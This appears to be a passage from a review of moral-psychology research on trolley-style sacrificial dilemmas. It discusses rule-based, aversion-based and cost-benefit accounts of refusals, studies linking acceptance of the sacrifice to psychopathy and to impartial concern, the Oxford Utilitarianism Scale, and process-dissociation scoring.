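Awad and colleagues think the order of the three cases is constant because it comes from basic cognitive processes that all people share. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they give no evidence for this. The objection is fair, since every society discourages violence and people in 42 countries could learn the same lesson. How often people accept the sacrifice varies by country. Acceptance was lower where people find it hard to replace their friends (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across countries). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who accept the sacrifice look untrustworthy, and that this hurts them more in such places. If they are right, some refusals partly reflect concern for reputation.

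### Rules that would produce the gap

The doctrine of double effect is the oldest candidate rule. In its usual form, it permits an act with a harmful effect if the act meets four conditions: it is not wrong in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to the good effect, and the good is large enough to justify the harm. Switch meets all four, but Footbridge fails the third because the man's body has to stop the trolley. People's judgments can follow the doctrine even if they have never heard of it, as long as they distinguish means from side effects and judge accordingly.

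Refusals follow moral rules to some extent. Hauser's survey included two further cases in which the side track loops back and one man on it dies. In the first, his body stops the trolley. In the second, a heavy object behind him stops it, and he dies only because he is in the way. The act and the number of deaths are the same, yet 56% found the act permissible in the first case and 72% in the second. Double effect predicts a difference here, unlike most other explanations.

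The doctrine cannot, however, explain the whole gap. It treats the trapdoor and the pole alike, but people everywhere in Bago's study found the pole worse. It also groups Loop with Footbridge, although acceptance in Loop is closer to acceptance in Switch. A defender could reply that, as Awad and colleagues note, many people find it hard to decide whether the death in Loop is intended.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, built double effect into a larger theory that compares moral judgment to grammar. English speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge actions through similar unconscious rules. On his account, a reader of a trolley story first works out the order and causes of events. The reader then identifies the good and bad effects and sorts them into the agent's goals, means and side effects. Finally, the reader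 applies concepts much like those of criminal law, such as battery, which is roughly harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. In Footbridge, the agent commits battery as a means to saving the five, whereas in Switch the battery is a side effect that the good outcome can justify.

This theory explains how people can judge a new case quickly and consistently. It may also solve the problem of the pole, because a shove is itself a battery, and an agent who uses the trapdoor avoids that particular battery. Mikhail's claim that part of this grammar is innate is harder to support. He argues that children draw distinctions nobody has taught them, but Shaun Nichols replies in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children could infer such rules from a few examples. If adults scold a child for knocking things over, but never for failing to catch things that others have knocked over, the child has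 good reason to conclude that the rule covers only what people do themselves.

Nichols and Ron Mallon had earlier studied whether people equate breaking a rule with acting wrongly. Their 2006 paper, *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, describes children whose mother has forbidden them to break her teacups. In one version, a toy train is about to smash several cups, and a child pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it breaks one cup instead. In the other, a toy truck is heading for the cups, and a child throws another cup at it to stop it. Participants judged whether the child had broken the rule and whether the act was wrong, all things considered. They were much more likely to say that the child who threw the cup had broken the rule, but most thought that neither child had done wrong overall.

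Few people are upset by a broken teacup, so this version of the trolley problem largely removes the emotional response. Participants still judged diverting and throwing differently, which suggests that people check an act against a rule even when they have no strong feelings about it. But they did not condemn throwing just because it broke the rule. Nichols and Mallon concluded that an overall verdict depends at least on whether the act breaks a rule, what good and harm it does, and how upsetting it is. When they changed Footbridge so that pushing the man would save billions of people from a deadly virus, many participants thought that the push broke a moral rule but was still the right thing to do.

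Asking both whether a rule was broken and whether the act was wrong also helps to separate different kinds of rule rejection. Someone who says "he broke a rule, but it was not wrong" recognises the rule and overrides it. Someone who says that no rule was broken may never have found the rule compelling, or may think that it has an exception for such cases. They would all give the same answer to the usual single question, which is whether the sacrifice is acceptable.

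### An aversion that needs no rule

Cushman (2013) proposes an explanation of the gap that doesn't rely on rules against harm. He draws on research into how animals and machines learn from rewards. A learner can choose an act by predicting its results, which requires some understanding of how the world works. It can also attach a value to the act itself, based on how similar acts turned out before. The second method is quick and takes little computation, but it doesn't account for unusual circumstances.

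Suppose a small child shoves other children. They cry, adults get angry, and shoving gradually comes to feel bad. Years later, the same person reads about a shove that would save five lives. They can predict that pushing would have the better result, but shoving still has the negative value they learned in childhood. Turning a switch has no such history, so no learned negative value counts against it. The person refuses to push in Footbridge without consulting a principle, much as someone might hesitate to eat chocolate shaped like a cockroach even though they know it is chocolate.

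In a 2012 experiment, *Simulating murder*, Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, yet their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements with no violent meaning. The pretend acts didn't break a rule against causing harm, because they caused none, so the participants seem to have been reacting to the acts themselves.

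This account gives a good explanation of the effect of personal force, which lowered ratings in all three groups of countries in Bago's study. It explains less well why acceptance differs between Switch and Loop, where the physical act is the same. Cushman answers that planning involves inner steps as well as movements. In Loop, the agent has to adopt "the trolley hits the man" as a step in the plan, and people may learn to dislike choosing such a step just as they learn to dislike shoving. That is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to distinguish from an unconscious version of double effect. The remaining difference is how people acquire the distinction. An aversion learned through experience should weaken or strengthen with experience, whereas a person can adopt a rule as soon as someone explains it.

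### Principles people can state

If people refuse because they hold a rule, we might expect them to be able to state it. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect and asked visitors to a website to rate the act in each story. When someone rated the two acts in a pair differently, they asked why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a difference between the stories that could explain the different ratings.

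| Principle | What people judged worse | Share who gave a sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Causing harm, compared with allowing it | About 80% |
| Contact | Harm that involves touching the victim | About 60% |
| Intention | Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | About 30% |

All three principles affected the ratings. Most people could state the first, and a majority could state the second, although some then doubted that touching someone ought to matter. Few could state the third. Some said they could not explain their ratings, and others appealed to facts that were the same in both stories. Many people therefore apply, without knowing it, the distinction at the centre of double effect, which theologians and philosophers have defended explicitly for centuries.

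Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite this study among the challenges to an older view in psychology that people make moral judgments by deliberately applying explicit principles. The study is good evidence against that view. In *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, Kahane and Conway both accept that most people do not approach these cases with a moral theory, though they disagree about much else.

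The study is much weaker evidence for a moral grammar. People who cannot state a principle might be following an unconscious rule, but they might also have an aversion whose source they don't know, or be weighing costs and benefits with weights they cannot report. Stating a principle also doesn't prove that it produced the judgment. Many people explained their ratings by contact with the victim, but in the stories contact usually came with personal force. When Bago and colleagues compared pushing by hand with pushing with a pole, which involves force without touching, they found no evidence that contact made a difference. People who mention contact may have noticed that pushing feels worse and picked its most visible feature as the explanation.

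### One comparison for both answers

The accounts so far all include something that opposes comparing lives. Dale Cohen and Minjung Ahn argued in *A subjective utilitarian theory of moral judgment* (2016) that a single comparison is enough to explain people's judgments. On their theory, people assign a personal value to each thing at stake and save whatever they value more. These values need not be impartial, so a person may value one friend above five strangers. "Utilitarian" in the title therefore refers to comparing values and has little to do with impartial maximisation.

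They asked people to estimate the value of 104 items, and used these estimates to work out how much the values of any two items overlapped. For example, nearly everyone values a child above a chair, so those values hardly overlap. Other participants then chose which of two items to save. The overlap accounted for more than 90% of the variation in choices and response times. Choices were slow when the values were close and fast when they were far apart, much as in Baron and Gürçay's conflict model.

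This is an impressive fit, and the researchers measured the values before they predicted the choices. But the experiments mainly varied what people could save. The same lives are at stake in Switch and Footbridge, so the gap between them depends on how the one person dies. To explain that gap, the theory has to include values for ways of killing as well as for people, and nobody has measured those values the way Cohen and Ahn measured the others.

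In *Deontological coherence* (2016), Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed another kind of single process, in which people adjust their beliefs until they fit together. In Footbridge, these beliefs include the man's right to life, the duty to help the five, how likely the plan is to work and what sort of person would carry it out. Each belief supports some of the others and conflicts with the rest. As one side gains the advantage, people revise their other beliefs to match it, including beliefs about the facts. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found in 2013 that people who condemned such acts on principle also tended to think they would do less good. On a simple cost-benefit theory, a low estimate of the benefits leads to refusal, but on Holyoak and Powell's theory, refusal can also lower the estimate.

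This theory includes rights and duties among the considerations people balance, so it is only partly a cost-benefit account. It predicts that considering one case can change how people judge another, and this does happen. Alex Wiegmann and colleagues reported in 2012 that people accept the sacrifice in Switch less often if they have just considered Footbridge, but that considering Switch first does little to raise acceptance in Footbridge. A coherence theory can explain this difference if the judgment about Footbridge is firmer, but something other than coherence must then explain why that judgment is so firm.

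In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) found that people consider turning the trolley in Switch acceptable but not required. People also object to turning it when one person would die either way. Someone who only counted lives would say that the agent must save the five, and would be indifferent between one death and another. The people in these experiments seem to require a good reason before anyone may cause a death, even from a distance. They could be weighing that requirement against the benefit or following a rule with an exception for large benefits.

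Some refusals may fit neither description well. *Resource rational contractualism* argues that psychologists have concentrated on forbidden acts and welfare and neglected agreement. It holds that people's moral thinking is organised around what those affected would agree to. Someone might then refuse in Footbridge because the man on the bridge could reasonably object to the plan. This would resemble following a rule in most cases, but we would expect the person to stop refusing if the man agreed to jump or if everyone had accepted the policy in advance.

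### A weighing that looks like a rule

Suppose a person counts each life saved as a benefit of 1 and subtracts a penalty for causing a death, which depends on how it happens. The penalty is 1.5 for turning a trolley onto someone and 12 for pushing someone in front of it. The person accepts if the benefit is greater than the penalty. In Switch, the result is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so they accept. In Footbridge, it is 5 − 12 = −7, so they refuse. The same method produces both answers, with no need for a rule or a separate alarm. The same penalties also reproduce Sheskin and Baumard's result, since turning the trolley to save one person by killing another gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the person refuses.

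A second person, a moderate deontologist, follows a rule against pushing people to their deaths but thinks it can be broken when at least 13 lives are at stake. This person's *T* for Footbridge is therefore 13. The table shows how the two people judge the push as the number of people on the track rises.

| Lives saved by the push | The person who weighs | The person with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −7: refuses easily | Refuses: the rule applies |
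| 12 | 0: cannot decide | Refuses: the rule applies |
| 13 | 1: just accepts | Accepts: the rule gives way |
| 100 | 88: accepts easily | Accepts: the rule has given way |

Their yes-or-no answers differ only at 12, where the first person has no preference. Asking about five lives therefore won't show which method either of them uses. Ratings of confidence would be more useful. The first person should become steadily less confident about refusing as the number rises from 5 to 12, whereas the second has no reason to waver until the number approaches 13. Changing the number of victims might also help. If two people had to be pushed, the first person would need to save more than 24. The second person's threshold might also double, but it might stay at 13 if the rule makes an exception for disasters of a certain size.

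Studies need to test the same people with many different numbers of lives at stake, because averages can mislead. Suppose 100 people all follow a rule against harm, but most make an exception when enough lives are at stake. Twenty do so at 3 lives, 20 at 10, 20 at 30 and 20 at 100, while the last 20 never do. Acceptance would be 20% with five lives at stake, 40% with 20, 60% with 50 and 80% with 500. This gradual rise would make the group appear to be weighing lives, even though each person is following a rule. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people were more willing to act in both the trolley and the footbridge case when more lives were at stake. The number of lives therefore affects refusals in Footbridge too, but we would expect this whether people weigh costs and benefits or follow rules with such exceptions.

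Białek and De Neys found that the numbers affect how confident people are when they refuse, which comes closer to a test. This would not happen if people followed a rule that excluded numbers from consideration. But it would happen on Nichols and Mallon's account, which combines a rule with a separate weighing of costs and benefits. Białek and De Neys's pairs of dilemmas also reverse which option saves more lives. A stricter test would ask the same person about saving, say, 5, 8 and 11 lives, with the sacrifice always saving more lives than it takes.

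The cost-benefit account also has a weakness, because the prices in the example were chosen after the answers were known. Anyone can choose a price of 12 once they know that people refuse to save five. To test the account, researchers would need to estimate the prices from some cases and use them to predict answers to others. A high score on a measure of sensitivity to norms, such as the N parameter of the CNI model, would not show whether people follow rules or weigh costs and benefits, because a norm could enter the judgment as a rule or as a price.

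Bago and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the test. Suppose that using someone as a means lowers an action's rating by a fixed amount, using personal force lowers it by another, and people simply add the two. Force should then lower ratings equally whether the death is a means or a side effect. The study had a case for each combination. In one that paired force with a side effect, the agent runs across a narrow bridge to reach a switch, knowing that this will knock a man off to his death. In Western countries, force lowered ratings by 1.23 points more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. Simple addition therefore doesn't fit the Western ratings, unless the rating scale itself distorts the differences. A rule against deliberately attacking people predicts the extra drop, because an attack requires both force and the aim of hitting the victim, but a learned aversion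 to violence predicts it too.

The evidence from the Eastern and Southern samples was mostly inconclusive. After exclusions, they had 323 and 690 people for this comparison, far short of the 1,800 the researchers had planned for each. Someone who thinks people weigh costs and benefits could also explain the extra drop in ratings without any rule, by multiplying the two penalties instead of adding them. That explanation is worth testing, but its defender would have to choose the formula before seeing the ratings.

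## Do people who accept the sacrifice care more about the greater good?

Most of the experiments so far changed the dilemma and recorded how people's answers changed. Researchers can also study what acceptance means by comparing people with one another. If people accept the sacrifice because they care about everyone's welfare, they should show more of that concern elsewhere too, for instance by giving more to strangers in poor countries. On most measures they do not, though it is harder to say what this implies about their reasons for accepting.

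### Setting aside one rule

Kahane, Everett and their colleagues set out the argument for this test in their 2015 paper, *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. They divide utilitarianism into a positive side, the impartial pursuit of everyone's welfare, and a negative side, the rejection of every rule that gets in the way of that pursuit. Someone who accepts the sacrifice in Footbridge has set aside one such rule in one very unusual situation, and may still put their own family first or think that criminals deserve to suffer even when punishing them does no good. Kahane and colleagues compare this with religion. An atheist rejects all religious rules, but someone who rejects a rule against eating pork has not moved towards atheism, and may be a fundamentalist Christian.

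An egoist can also set aside the rule against harm, although he gains nothing from either answer in Footbridge. Kahane and colleagues still expect him to accept the sacrifice, because he gives the rule no weight and trading one life for five at least resembles the calculations he makes for himself.

Their test requires only that people who often accept the sacrifice lean a little further toward utilitarianism than people who refuse, for example by thinking that we should give some of our money to the distant poor. They don't have to be consistent utilitarians, which hardly anyone is. If people accept the sacrifice out of concern for the greater good, they should hold such views more often than people who refuse. If they accept it only because they lack an aversion to violence, they should hold these views about as often as others, and if they accept it because of a generally antisocial outlook,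 they should hold them less often.

Two earlier findings gave reason to doubt that people who accept the sacrifice care more about the greater good. In a 2012 study by Kahane's group, they were no more willing than others to approve of a lie that would do more good than harm. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, who accept the sacrifice more often than other people, also reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though accepting would leave both players with more money.

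### Callous people accept more often

The finding that drew the most attention is about personality. In *The Mismeasure of Morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including Switch and Footbridge, and three questionnaires. The first measured psychopathy, a combination of low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". The second measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people. The third measured how meaningless the students found life, on the theory that someone who sees no meaning in it might treat the dilemmas as simple arithmetic.

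Acceptance of the sacrifice correlated with psychopathy (0.38), Machiavellianism (0.35) and meaninglessness (0.21). When Bartels and Pizarro analyzed the three together, along with gender and the wish to make a good impression, psychopathy and Machiavellianism each still predicted acceptance, but meaninglessness did not.

These students were not psychiatric patients or offenders, and the questionnaire could not diagnose psychopathy. Several studies of patients and offenders had found no reliable link. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that people in an institution may give the answers they think a normal person would, since their treatment or release could depend on how they answer.

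A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in acceptance. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 62% of the more psychopathic half of the students would also be in the more accepting half, compared with 38% of the less psychopathic half. That is a real difference, but many people who accept the sacrifice are not especially callous.

The choice of dilemmas also inflated the link. In nine of the 14, the killing saves the respondent's own life as well as other people's. In one, you command a submarine that is running out of air and can shoot an injured crew member so that the rest of you reach the surface. The correlation between acceptance and psychopathy averages 0.27 across those nine dilemmas and 0.15 across the other five. For Machiavellianism, the averages are 0.27 and 0.09. But three of the other five involve only flipping a switch, so the two groups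 differ in more than self-interest. In the remaining two, Footbridge and a case in which a surgeon kills a healthy patient for his organs, acceptance still had correlations of 0.20 and 0.22 with psychopathy but almost none with Machiavellianism. Self-interest may therefore explain why manipulative people accept more often, but it does not fully explain why callous people do.

Bartels and Pizarro conclude that people come to accept the sacrifice in at least two ways, one through deliberation and one through a weak aversion to causing death. They were criticizing the practice, then common in psychology, of treating refusal as an error of reasoning. If accepting the sacrifice is the correct answer, they argue, the best moral judges are people whom most of us would consider immoral. They add that this does not bear on whether utilitarianism is true, since the character of the people who agree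 with a theory cannot settle that.

### Four tests of impartial concern

A link with callousness does not rule out a link with concern for the greater good. Some people may accept the sacrifice because they are cold and others because they are principled, and the first group could make the second hard to detect. In four studies of Americans recruited online, Kahane and colleagues looked for the second group directly. They also controlled for psychopathy by estimating the correlation that would remain among people with equal psychopathy scores.

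In the first study, 194 people read four dilemmas like Footbridge and said whether one should do the killing and how wrong it would be. They also judged six cases of dishonest business, such as an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by $3,000 a year. People who more often accepted the sacrifice scored higher on primary psychopathy, the callous and selfish side of the trait (0.29), and were more lenient about the business cases (0.25). Padding expenses involves no violence and saves no one, so lacking an aversion specifically to physical harm would not explain the leniency. Psychopathy explained much of the link between acceptance and leniency, which was no longer significant once psychopathy was controlled for. People who rated the killing as less wrong were still slightly more lenient (0.16).

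Kahane and colleagues recognised that this result is ambiguous, since a utilitarian might also be relaxed about conventional rules. In their second study they therefore examined the positive side of utilitarianism, its concern for the greater good. They asked 283 people how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity working in the developing world, how closely they identified with humanity as a whole compared with their own community and country, and how far they agreed with three forms of egoism. People who accepted the sacrifice more often said they would give slightly less, and they agreed slightly more with rational egoism, the view that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interest (0.16). They were not reliably more or less likely to believe that selfishness is morally right, or that everyone is selfish deep down.

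In four of the eight dilemmas in this study, the killing would save only other people. In the other four, including a version of the crying-baby case, it would also save the respondent. Participants accepted the killing more often when they stood to benefit, which should make no difference to an impartial maximiser. The dilemmas in which they stood to benefit also produced most of the unflattering correlations. Acceptance in these correlated at −0.18 with donations and 0.19 with rational egoism. In the dilemmas where only others would benefit, the figures were −0.04 and 0.09, neither significant. Even there, people who rated the killing as less wrong agreed more with rational egoism (0.15), so some connection remains. But the correlations come largely from cases where respondents would be saving themselves, so it is misleading to treat them as evidence that people who would push a stranger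 to save other strangers are egoists.

Kahane and colleagues also write that the moral judgments of people high in psychopathy are often highly responsive to self-interest, but this claim goes beyond their evidence. Self-interest had a significantly larger effect on people with high scores than on those with low scores only when participants predicted what they would actually do. Such predictions are not moral judgments. The difference was not significant for whether participants thought the killing was right, or for how wrong they thought it was.

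The third study asked 190 people about four moral views that utilitarians typically hold, such as that well-off people in the West have a duty to help the poor in developing countries, and that people should make sacrifices now to protect future generations. Answers to the four questions correlated reasonably well, and people who agreed with these views also said they would give much more of the imaginary bonus (0.49). Acceptance of the sacrifice was unrelated to these views. It was also unrelated to psychopathy, which surprised the researchers and suggests that the link with callousness, though often found, does not appear reliably in samples of this size.

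People can hold utilitarian values and still doubt that foreign aid works. So for their fourth study, with 232 participants, Kahane and colleagues wrote seven stories that stated which choice would do more good. In one, a man can save either his mother or an important peace negotiator; in another, a man can buy a car or give the money to disaster victims. Participants rated how wrong it would be to choose the option that did less good. As a whole, these ratings were almost unrelated to the ratings of the sacrificial dilemmas.

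The researchers then used factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. The sacrificial dilemmas formed one group. The new stories formed two groups: one mostly about giving up one's own money or comfort, and one about putting the greater good before one's family or country. The table shows the main results of the four studies. A positive figure means people who were more favourable to the sacrifice scored higher.

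| Study | Participants | Compared with | Correlation | With psychopathy controlled for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Leniency about dishonest business | 0.25 | Not significant |
| 2 | 283 | Imaginary donation | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 190 | Views on global poverty and future generations | About 0 | About 0 |
| 4 | 232 | Giving up one's own money or comfort | About 0 | About 0 |
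| 4 | 232 | Putting the greater good before family or country | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The last row is an exception. People who were more favourable to the sacrifice were somewhat more willing to put the greater good before their family or country. Kahane and colleagues attribute this mainly to psychopathy, since people with weak attachments find it easier to treat a parent like a stranger. But controlling for psychopathy lowered the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.11. The lower figure was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the correlation had disappeared.

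The fourth study also gave participants up to a dollar of real money, which they could keep or give to an effective charity. The average gift was 36 cents, and 41% of people gave nothing. Donations were not significantly related to accepting the sacrifice, to psychopathy, or to the answers about helping strangers, so the measure probably didn't capture generosity at all. The result is therefore not evidence for or against a link between acceptance and generosity.

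Together, the null results from the four studies make a strong link between acceptance and impartial concern very unlikely, as Kahane and colleagues say, but the studies could have missed a weak one. With 190 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.14 in either direction. Kahane and colleagues did find a weak link in their next project.

### One scale for harm and another for impartiality

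If ordinary people can hold one side of utilitarianism without the other, researchers need a separate measure of each. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale for this purpose in 2018, and researchers have since given it to language models too. Kahane, Everett and their colleagues collected more than 90 statements from the writings of utilitarians, their critics and earlier psychologists. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of the theory, rated how well each statement separated utilitarians from other people. The researchers revised the statements in response, kept 77, and asked 960 people online to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

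Factor analysis produced four groups of statements. One concerned traditional morality, such as retribution and sexual purity, and another concerned lying and promises. The researchers dropped both, partly because many non-utilitarians would answer those statements as a utilitarian does. The finished scale has nine statements in the remaining two groups.

Five of the nine items on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measure impartial beneficence, or how far people endorse equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when this requires personal sacrifice. They include the claims that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could do others a great deal of good, and that failing to help someone is just as wrong as harming them. The other four measure instrumental harm, or how willing people are to harm some people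 as a means to a greater good. They include the claims that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and that it is sometimes morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage if this saves more lives overall.

A committed utilitarian would agree with all nine statements. Among ordinary people, however, a high score on one scale barely predicts a high score on the other. The correlation was 0.04 in the sample of 960 and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. Very few people scored like utilitarians on both scales, and only 4% of the second sample averaged 5 or more across all nine statements.

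Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* suggests two explanations: studying philosophy pushes people towards consistency, or the subject attracts people with an unusual psychology. The correlation was as high among graduate students as among their seniors, so if studying philosophy is responsible, its effect comes early. Recruitment may also have raised the correlation. The researchers deliberately approached some institutions that lean towards utilitarianism and others that oppose it, and sampling from both ends of a debate makes the views within each position look more closely connected than they are among philosophers generally.

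The sample of 282 also completed other measures. The next table gives their correlations with each scale.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Primary psychopathy | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Imaginary donation | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism | 0.37 | 0.16 |
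| Rating the sacrifice as less wrong | 0.21 | 0.32 |

People who feel more empathic concern, or sympathy for people in trouble, score higher on the impartial beneficence scale and lower on the instrumental harm scale. Several earlier studies reported that empathic people are less "utilitarian", but they all used sacrificial dilemmas, so their finding probably applies only to instrumental harm.

Psychopathy does not show the same reversal. In this sample, people who scored higher on it were more willing to endorse instrumental harm, but their scores had no reliable relation to impartial beneficence. However, agreeing on a questionnaire that everyone's welfare matters equally doesn't require acting on it. The correlation with donations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the donation question and one of the five impartial beneficence statements both ask about giving away money.

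The last row of the table fits poorly with the conclusion that Kahane's group reached in 2015. People who endorsed impartial beneficence also tended to find the sacrifice less wrong. This correlation of 0.21 is not significantly smaller than the one for instrumental harm, the scale meant to measure the attitude that the dilemmas bring out. The two scales overlap so little that the correlation would still be about 0.18 after allowing for the overlap.

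*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* calls this result surprising and suggests several explanations. The researchers had chosen statements that would work together as a single scale, which may have removed the statements most opposed to instrumental harm. The new dilemmas asked whether a character called Adam should push the man, whereas the old ones asked whether "you" should. And people who gave low ratings of wrongness might think the killing is merely permissible. The scale's wording may also contribute, because a person who agrees that failing to help is as bad as doing harm has already given up a main reason for refusing in Footbridge, whether or not they feel any concern for distant strangers. Analyzing the five statements separately could test this.

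The separation was clearer when the question was a concrete choice. The researchers used three of the earlier stories, about helping distant strangers, avoiding harm to animals and not favouring one's own country. Answers correlated at 0.50 with impartial beneficence and at 0.07 with instrumental harm, which was not significant.

### Several ways of being a little utilitarian

Everett and Kahane (2020) generalize from these results in *Switching Tracks?* by asking two questions about any judgment that psychologists call utilitarian. The first is whether the thinking behind it resembles utilitarian reasoning in that case or only happens to reach the same answer. The second is whether the same thinking also leads people to utilitarian answers on other subjects, such as global poverty or the treatment of animals.

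On the first question, Everett and Kahane accept that some people who favour the sacrifice want to save more lives. But nearly every moral theory says that saving more lives is better, other things being equal. Utilitarians also think that one must kill one person to save two, or 50 to save 52, and Everett and Kahane know of no evidence that ordinary people believe this. On the second question, they cite the missing correlations and an experiment that encouraged people to rely on intuition. This made participants less willing to accept the sacrifice, as the dual-process model predicts, but had no comparable effect on their views about self-sacrifice and impartial concern. One experiment is weak evidence that the two kinds of judgment depend on different processes, and Everett and Kahane say the matter needs more research.

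They propose that psychologists stop sorting people into utilitarians and deontologists, because a person can be close to utilitarianism on some dimensions and not on others. Researchers have identified two of these dimensions in the data so far, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Sacrificial dilemmas are still a good way to study instrumental harm. Studying impartial beneficence requires dilemmas in which a person must give something up or pass over people close to them to do the most good.

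This division is sensible, though the number two depends partly on the researchers' decisions. Their analysis found four groups of statements, and they kept the ones they considered central to utilitarianism. Everett and Kahane do not claim that the list is complete. They also apply to impartial beneficence the suspicion that Kahane's group had raised about sacrifice, that endorsing it doesn't guarantee concern for everyone. Just as some people endorse harm because violence doesn't bother them, some may be impartial because they have weak ties to family and country or care little about themselves. The fourth study of 2015 contains a hint of this, since people higher in psychopathy were more willing than others to put the greater good before their relatives.

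### Differences between people and reasons for a judgment

All these studies compare people, and a correlation across people may not show why any of them judged as they did. Suppose ten people care equally about the five workers in Footbridge and differ only in how strongly the idea of pushing repels them. The four who are least repelled accept the sacrifice, and the other six refuse. A researcher would find that acceptance is related to weak aversion but not to concern for the workers, since all ten are equally concerned. Yet the four accepted in order to save the workers, and none of them would push if it saved nobody. Their weaker aversion explains why they accepted when the others refused, but their reason for accepting was a concern that all ten share.

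Kahane and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that psychologists who speak of a "utilitarian bias" mean a general tendency, and that their own studies found no such tendency. They are right, and this is their most secure conclusion. They also point out that in other researchers' experiments, acceptance varied with whether the people to be killed or saved were compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, and Black or white. An impartial maximiser would ignore these differences. But someone who would push one person to save five compatriots and not to save five foreigners still wants to save lives, however unfairly they value them. Partiality is therefore evidence against impartial maximisation, but it does not show that the person cares about nobody.

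They think people who accept the sacrifice are usually following the ordinary idea that it is better, other things being equal, to save more people. Someone can hold that idea without wanting to maximise welfare or having much sympathy for strangers abroad. It still involves concern for the people on the track, and it is compatible with a weak attachment to the rule against killing.

The near-zero correlation between the two Oxford scales supports this reading more than the view that willingness to harm comes mainly from indifference to other people. If that view were right, people who endorsed instrumental harm should have tended to reject impartial beneficence, and the correlation should have been clearly negative. In the sample of 282, 24% of people scored above the midpoint for instrumental harm and 35% for impartial beneficence. If the two attitudes were independent, about one person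 in twelve would be above the midpoint on both. These people would be willing to break the rule against harm and would also think that everyone's welfare counts equally, and a questionnaire about callousness would not identify them.

To distinguish people who accept the sacrifice out of concern for the greater good from people who are callous, an experimenter has to ask the same person about a similar killing that does no good. Conway and colleagues took this approach to answer Kahane's criticism.

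## Can concern for outcomes be separated from indifference to harm?

If someone would kill one person to save five but would not do so for a much smaller benefit, the size of the benefit matters to them. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) introduced a measure based on this idea. It gives each person one score for sensitivity to outcomes (U) and another for rejection of harm (D), whereas earlier studies placed people on a single scale from refusal to acceptance.

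Psychologists first developed this method, called process dissociation, to study memory. It compares situations where two mental processes would produce the same response with situations where they would produce different ones. According to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Conway and Gawronski were the first to apply it to moral dilemmas.

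### Two versions of each story

The usual set has ten stories, each with an incongruent and a congruent version. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes the crying-baby pair. In the incongruent version, smothering the baby stops soldiers from finding and murdering a group of townspeople. In the congruent version, it only saves the townspeople from hard labour. The wording is otherwise the same, and participants say whether smothering the baby is appropriate in each version.

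In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) use pairs of dilemmas in which the act and the victim stay the same and only the benefit shrinks, whereas Białek and De Neys reversed the numbers in their congruent dilemmas. In one pair, a firefighter can get five people out of a burning building only by smashing in a wall, which will trap and kill someone else. The five would otherwise die in one version and be injured in the other. The method assumes that outcomes and the rule against harm both favour refusing in the version with the smaller benefit, which is disputable for some of the stories.

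### From answers to scores

The model behind the scores assumes that, with probability U, the better outcome determines a person's answer. If it does not, the person rejects the harm with probability D and otherwise accepts it.

Let *r*₁ be the share of congruent dilemmas in which someone rejects the harm, and *r*₂ the share of incongruent ones. In a congruent dilemma, the better outcome comes from refusing, so the person refuses if either consideration settles the matter:

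*r*₁ = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, the better outcome comes from accepting. The person therefore refuses only if the outcome fails to settle the matter and rejection of harm then does:

*r*₂ = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) leaves D:

U = *r*₁ − *r*₂

D = *r*₂ / (1 − U)

Suppose two people each reject the harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. Anna rejects it in 90% of the congruent ones, so her U is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and her D is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Ben rejects it in 50% of the congruent ones, so his U is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and his D is 0.50 / 1 = 0.50. The usual score counts only answers to incongruent dilemmas, so Anna and Ben get the same score. But Ben accepts killing just as often when it achieves little as when it saves lives, so overall his answers do not depend on how much good the killing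 does, though they may depend on who the victim is or how he feels that day.

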